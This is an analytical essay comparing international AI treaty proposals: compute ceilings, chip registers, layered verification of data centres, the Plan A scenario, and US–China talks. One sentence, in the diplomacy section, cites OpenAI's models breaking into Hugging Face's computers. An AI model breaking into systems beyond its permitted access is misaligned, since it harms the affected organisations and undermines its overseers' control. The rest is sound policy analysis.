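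### The draft, article by article

Articles I and II state the aim and define the terms. Anyone who breaks the training limits without permission counts as trying to build a superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent. Low-precision operations count in full, so a developer cannot shrink its total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic.

Article III gives control to an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China. Both must agree to every decision, and either can overrule the Coalition Technical Body, which would coordinate the inspections. In an emergency the head of that body can change a compute threshold at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

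Article IV bans any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. It also bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further, because people can already download many models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute before starting. One American and one Chinese inspector, both on site, must then approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission.

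Article V gives each country 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared site that inspectors can visit, or to declare the site where it already stands. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely. Governments must update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, so countries can't take working chips off the list by reporting them broken. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, at 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, would take a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24.

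Under Article VI, inspectors follow new chips from the factory, and any factory they cannot track must stop making chips. Normally, only treaty members can buy chips. Sales of chipmaking equipment need the consent of both Council members even when the buyer is a treaty member, because a factory stays useful much longer than a chip. Article VII puts inspectors, cameras and power meters in the declared sites. If the inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the operator must switch the chips off. Inspectors could also require slow cables between chips, which are good enough for serving customers but not for training a large model.

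Articles VIII and IX restrict research. Article X covers intelligence and whistleblowers, and provides for "challenge inspections" of suspected sites, at most 20 a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. Articles XI and XII cover disputes and the use of force. The last three articles let the technical body test models, provide for amendments, and require a withdrawing country to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

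The rule for challenge inspections is seriously flawed because both Council members, the United States and China, must approve each one. Either could therefore block inspections of its own sites. Scher and colleagues took the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. An AI treaty would need a similar rule, or the two countries with the most compute would be the hardest to inspect.

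### How many chips each ceiling allows

Other plans would ban much less. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" that would stop large training runs through tracking, limits built into chips, and controls on production and trade. Koopmanschap and Barten list its ceiling as 10^25 FLOP, and list 10^27 FLOP for both *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The table converts each ceiling into the number of H100s that would reach it in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

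| Plan | Ceiling (FLOP) | H100s needed in 90 days | Licensing or monitoring starts at | Could inspectors police the ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 320 | 10^22 FLOP, or more than 16 H100s | Only with a nearly complete chip inventory |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 3,200 | No figure | Partly: satellites may miss a site this small |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 320,000 | 10^25 FLOP, or about 100 H100s | Yes |
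| Aguirre | 10^27 | 320,000 | 10^25 FLOP, or about 1,000 H100s | Yes |

The highest ceilings on training compute would be the easiest for inspectors to enforce, but they would prevent the least. A secret site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites reliably find, would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, but no model with a public compute estimate has used that much. In the plans of Miotti and Aguirre, most of the safety would therefore have to come from the licences that developers need above 10^25 FLOP, and from the quality of the examination for each licence.

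Both plans also limit the speed of a cluster, and in Miotti's plan this matters more than the limit on total compute. His maximum of 10^19 FLOP/s, about 10,000 H100s, would allow only about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. Aguirre would allow ten times that speed, enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in nine and a half months. A speed limit is easier to check than a limit on total compute, because inspectors can count the chips in a building without knowing what the chips are computing.

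A violation at 10^24 FLOP needs only a few hundred chips, too few for satellites to find. The ban that Scher and colleagues propose would therefore depend on sales records, informers and searches by domestic police, and a government that wanted to cheat could secretly withhold these.

Their ceiling also allows more capable models now than when they chose it. In August 2025, 10^24 FLOP was a little below what the best openly available models had needed for training. If the compute needed for a given capability has since fallen sixfold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP today can achieve what would have taken about 10^25 then. If it has fallen sixteenfold a year, the equivalent is about 4 × 10^25. To forbid the same capabilities now, the ceiling would have to be between about 2.5 × 10^22 and 9 × 10^22 FLOP. The 16 H100s that anyone may keep unmonitored could do that much computation in six weeks to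 five and a half months.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents a scenario with a different kind of agreement, called Plan A, under which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan, at its simplest, as an arms control deal that lets each country take time over safety without fearing that the other will race ahead.

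Plan A would let AI advance under supervision for years before a pause. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary, the two governments would jointly control the chip supply and monitor data centres. Developers would scale up quickly in the early 2030s, then pause in the mid-2030s with models as able as human geniuses and use them for alignment research. The plan allows one to two years to develop the verification technology and assumes about ten years before anyone could build up a dangerous amount of compute that inspectors cannot track.

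The plan aims to track 98.5% of chips. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, the remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000. If one owner gathered them all, they could match GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute in 90 days. The plan allows for some secret computing, on the grounds that it would be too small to matter. In its scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at a time when the world has 200 million, half of them used for AI research. Developers working openly would then have 200 times as much research compute as the covert project. By the formula in which progress depends on research compute to the power 0.45, they would improve their methods about 11 times as fast, if both had the same researchers.

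That advantage largely disappears if the secret project can read the open developers' results, and Plan A requires companies to publish their new algorithms. A joint body then decides which ones are too dangerous to use. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that this would build up a store of banned methods that anyone willing to cheat could adopt almost immediately. During the 2030s, more companies and countries would also acquire enough chips to use these methods. Forethought fears that a single defector could reach superintelligence within a week. The one-week estimate is speculative, but the worry is sound because the pause would be least stable after several years of chip production and published research.

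Scher and colleagues respond to the same problem by stopping research, while Plan A makes research open so that no company can gain a secret lead. Openness is much easier to enforce on honest companies than a ban and gives outsiders a chance to spot danger, but it also helps cheats more. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, the Plan A team disagreed about covert projects and still has "substantial uncertainty". In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan replies that an illegal project would struggle to stay hidden.

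### Checking a rival's data centres

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) divides the inspectors' work into three jobs: finding the chips, showing that known chips are not doing a large training run, and confirming that the results of a model's safety tests are genuine. A ban on large runs needs only the first two, but a licensing system like those Miotti and Aguirre propose would need all three.

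*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of evidence for checking compliance, based on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a protected log of what it ran | A state might tamper with the design or the factory |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined read the data passing between chips | Needs new equipment that nobody has tested against a determined cheat |
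| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare declared jobs with the physical activity of the chips | Needs a trusted cluster to rerun samples |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Each country spies on the other | Hard to show the evidence to anyone else |

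The third layer works like a financial audit. Suppose power readings show that a site's chips could have done 10^25 FLOP in a month, but the operator's declared jobs add up to 9 × 10^24. The operator has to explain the missing tenth. Inspectors also rerun a sample of the declared jobs on a small cluster that both sides trust, to check that the operator hasn't invented work to fill the gap. They need a good estimate of how efficiently each job should run, because an operator could claim that an efficient job ran inefficiently and use the spare capacity for something else. Baker and colleagues list making this estimate as an unsolved problem.

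Six layers are valuable if they fail independently. If each had only an even chance of catching a violation, all six would miss about one violation in 64. But the first three need access to the chips or their equipment. At a secret site full of older chips, only the last three are likely to help, and at the same odds they would all miss one violation in eight. Governments could also use those three soonest. Baker and colleagues expect determined cheats to get round the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

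The proposal covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. This scope suits a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP or more, but it excludes a run of 10^24 FLOP on 320 chips. Anyone who adopts the lowest ceiling would have to extend these methods to far smaller sites, and Baker and colleagues deliberately excluded small-scale computing to protect privacy.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, many of these measures also appear in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues for the Oxford Martin School. The report includes inspectors, cameras, devices on and off the chip, informers, and satellite and aerial surveillance. It also covers ways to prevent violations, such as approval before training, chips that need a licence to run, and limits on connections between chips. Prevention is worth the extra intrusion where a violation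 could succeed in days, because evidence that arrives a month later would be of little use.

### What each national measure would become

Most of a treaty's parts have some national forerunner, but each would have to change.

| National measure | Role in a treaty | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Training-compute threshold | Limit | A number that triggers duties becomes a ceiling, with one counting rule for every country |
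| Company report | Declaration | Governments declare runs before they start and let foreign inspectors see the evidence |
| Chip register | Inventory | Other countries can check it, and it covers much smaller clusters |
| Export licence | Supply control | Buyers qualify by accepting monitoring, whatever their nationality |
| Company audit | Inspection | Inspectors answer to more than one government and prepare for deception by a state |

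The first two changes are mainly legal. California and the European Union already count compute used for reinforcement learning, as the draft treaty does, and developers are already expected to estimate a run's compute in advance under the European rule. But Ansari points out that neither the European law nor the revoked American order provided an independent technical check on the figures companies report. A rival government would not accept declarations without such a check.

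Export licensing would have to change most. The United States now refuses or restricts chip sales to Chinese companies because of where they are based. Under the draft treaty, a Chinese company at a monitored site could normally buy the same chips as an American company, while a company from a country outside the treaty could not. The licensing staff and their knowledge of the supply chain would still be useful.

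### What no country has tried at home

No country gives a rival's officials the right to enter its AI data centres. Under the draft treaty, Chinese inspectors would examine the training code of American companies, and American inspectors would do the same in China. They could not take any data away, and military sites could use more automated checks and admit fewer foreigners. The concession for military sites is sensible, but it also gives a cheating government an obvious place to put a secret project. The two countries could test how much access inspectors need by each opening one ordinary commercial site before they negotiate over sensitive ones.

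Limits on algorithm research would be even harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues would ban work on much cheaper general-purpose training, methods for training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chip designs. Medical and other specialised AI research could continue. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, so officials could conceivably track most of them. But around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and AI agents now do a growing share of the research.

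The nearest American precedent for a ban on AI research is a 1946 law that made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anybody produced it. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine from publishing an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such a law violates freedom of speech. A ban on AI research would reach much further into private industry, but the draft's fixed ceiling depends on it. Without the ban, Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to last only a few years before ordinary computers become dangerous, and they assume that the compute needed falls only threefold a year.

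The third gap is the lack of an agreed response to violations. In the draft, a country accused of cheating must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. These deadlines are short for diplomacy, but Amazon's New Carlisle campus, with about 700,000 H100-equivalents, could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about four days. Slow cables would help because the operator would have to rewire the site before training anything large, and inspectors would notice.

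If talks fail, the draft allows sanctions, then cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Members would promise not to treat a measured strike as an act of aggression, but that promise is very hard to believe between two nuclear powers. The Council could not order a response, because the accused country has a veto. In practice, the United States and China would each try to deter cheating by threatening to leave the treaty and resume its own development, which works only if neither has fallen far behind.

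### Whether early measures help or hinder

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) argues from the history of arms control that governments should build a verification system early, even if it is incomplete, with legal powers and precedents that let them close its gaps quickly once they want to. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) also recommends preparing now for a time when governments are much more worried about AI.

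A chip register is the best example of what early work can contribute. Owners have little reason to hide chips from a register that isn't tied to a ban, so its early entries would give later inspectors a fairly accurate baseline. The register could also speed up the work of adding secure monitoring features to existing chips. Scher and colleagues think engineers could do this in one or two years once the features exist, but only if somebody already knows where the chips are.

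One-sided controls have more mixed effects. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Export controls created the market for those chips, which are among the hardest for treaty inspectors to find because their paperwork is false or missing. Owners will not declare chips they expect to lose. A treaty would probably need an amnesty, and Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy the chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who bring them in.

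The export controls add to China's mistrust of inspection, but they also give the United States something to offer, since it could let China buy Nvidia's best chips in return for accepting monitoring. That offer becomes less valuable every year as Huawei's chips improve, so if the United States intends to trade the controls for a treaty, it should do so while China still wants Nvidia's chips.

National definitions can also hinder a treaty. Companies and regulators in Europe have organised their work around a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and those in California around 10^26, and both will resist a treaty with a different number or counting rule. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts revise the threshold regularly, lowering it when a model reaches a known level of capability with less compute than before. National laws that already worked this way would be much easier to bring under a common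 rule.

Legislators may also pass a weak law and think they have dealt with the problem. California's plans to strengthen SB 53 are mildly reassuring, but the federal proposals to override state laws are more worrying. Early measures are most likely to help a treaty when they produce records that another country could check and leave officials free to tighten the rules.

### Where diplomacy stands

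In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the next exchange was due by November.

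If an American model broke into a Chinese company's computers, as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, officials could use the incident channel to explain that it was an accident before China treated it as an attack.

Scher and colleagues lay out six stages towards their treaty. In the first, leaders issue joint declarations and governments begin to track chips. The second adds secure channels, yearly confidential disclosures about important AI systems and data-centre locations, and notice of large training runs. The parties do not negotiate limits or test ways to verify them until the third. The United States and China have agreed on a channel and made a joint statement about military AI, so they have completed parts of the first two stages. Notice of training runs would be a modest next step, but the US government cannot notify China of runs that American companies have not reported.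 A federal law requiring companies to report them would remove that obstacle.

Other efforts involve more countries but require less of them. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He cannot make any country join such a framework. Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States and China, which together have received about 82% of the world's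 AI compute since 2022, did not sign.

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies urged the American government in July to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This request is more specific than the diplomatic declarations and fits the technical need better, because the devices that Baker and colleagues describe will take years to build and test whether or not governments are negotiating a treaty. The two governments could fund the work jointly without agreeing on any limit.

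Arms control agreements usually take a long time to negotiate. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty followed nine years of intermittent talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. Even if the compute needed for a given capability fell only threefold a year, it would fall about 20,000-fold in nine years. Negotiators would have to finish much sooner or agree first on the parts that do not depend on a fixed compute threshold, such as the inventory and the right to inspect.

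### What cheaper training does to these plans

Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP started an argument about whether treaty plans can still work. One commenter, backslashN, called it "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute, because unmonitored clusters may soon be able to train dangerous models, if they cannot already. In the same thread, 2001zhaozhao concluded that secret projects are easier than Plan A assumed, so the plan's pause could not last as long. Frontier models need less compute than people thought, and better methods seem easier to find.

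Vladimir Nesov replies that the answer depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, which may be more than the typical Claude model used. He guesses that Anthropic's next very large model, whose training the company has postponed until January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If the most dangerous capabilities appear first in models that large, inspectors could still anticipate them.

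Both sides are right about different dangers. Large clusters should still matter for reaching a new capability first, because developers need so many experiments to find new methods. An agreement between the United States and China to limit large clusters could therefore slow the development of new capabilities. The disclosure does much more damage to plans to keep others from acquiring an existing capability. A pause of several years has to slow new capabilities and also keep existing ones from spreading, because models that are at the frontier when the pause begins will become easy to copy while it lasts.

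Better training methods would weaken some plans more than others. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have been legal under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, so Miotti's and Aguirre's plans would depend even more on licensing. A ceiling of 10^24 would still have banned models of that size, but each year of better methods would let developers do more below it unless the research ban worked. Plan A falls between these, and two of its provisions conflict, since it tolerates some untracked chips but publishes the methods that make those chips more useful. Plan A could reduce the danger by keeping the most efficient methods confidential among inspectors and licensed developers, but it would then lose the openness that was meant to build trust.

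Every plan would also need a more complete inventory as training requires less compute. If a dangerous run needed only 10^24 FLOP, a register of 20 million H100-equivalents that missed one chip in 60,000 would omit enough chips to complete the run in 90 days.
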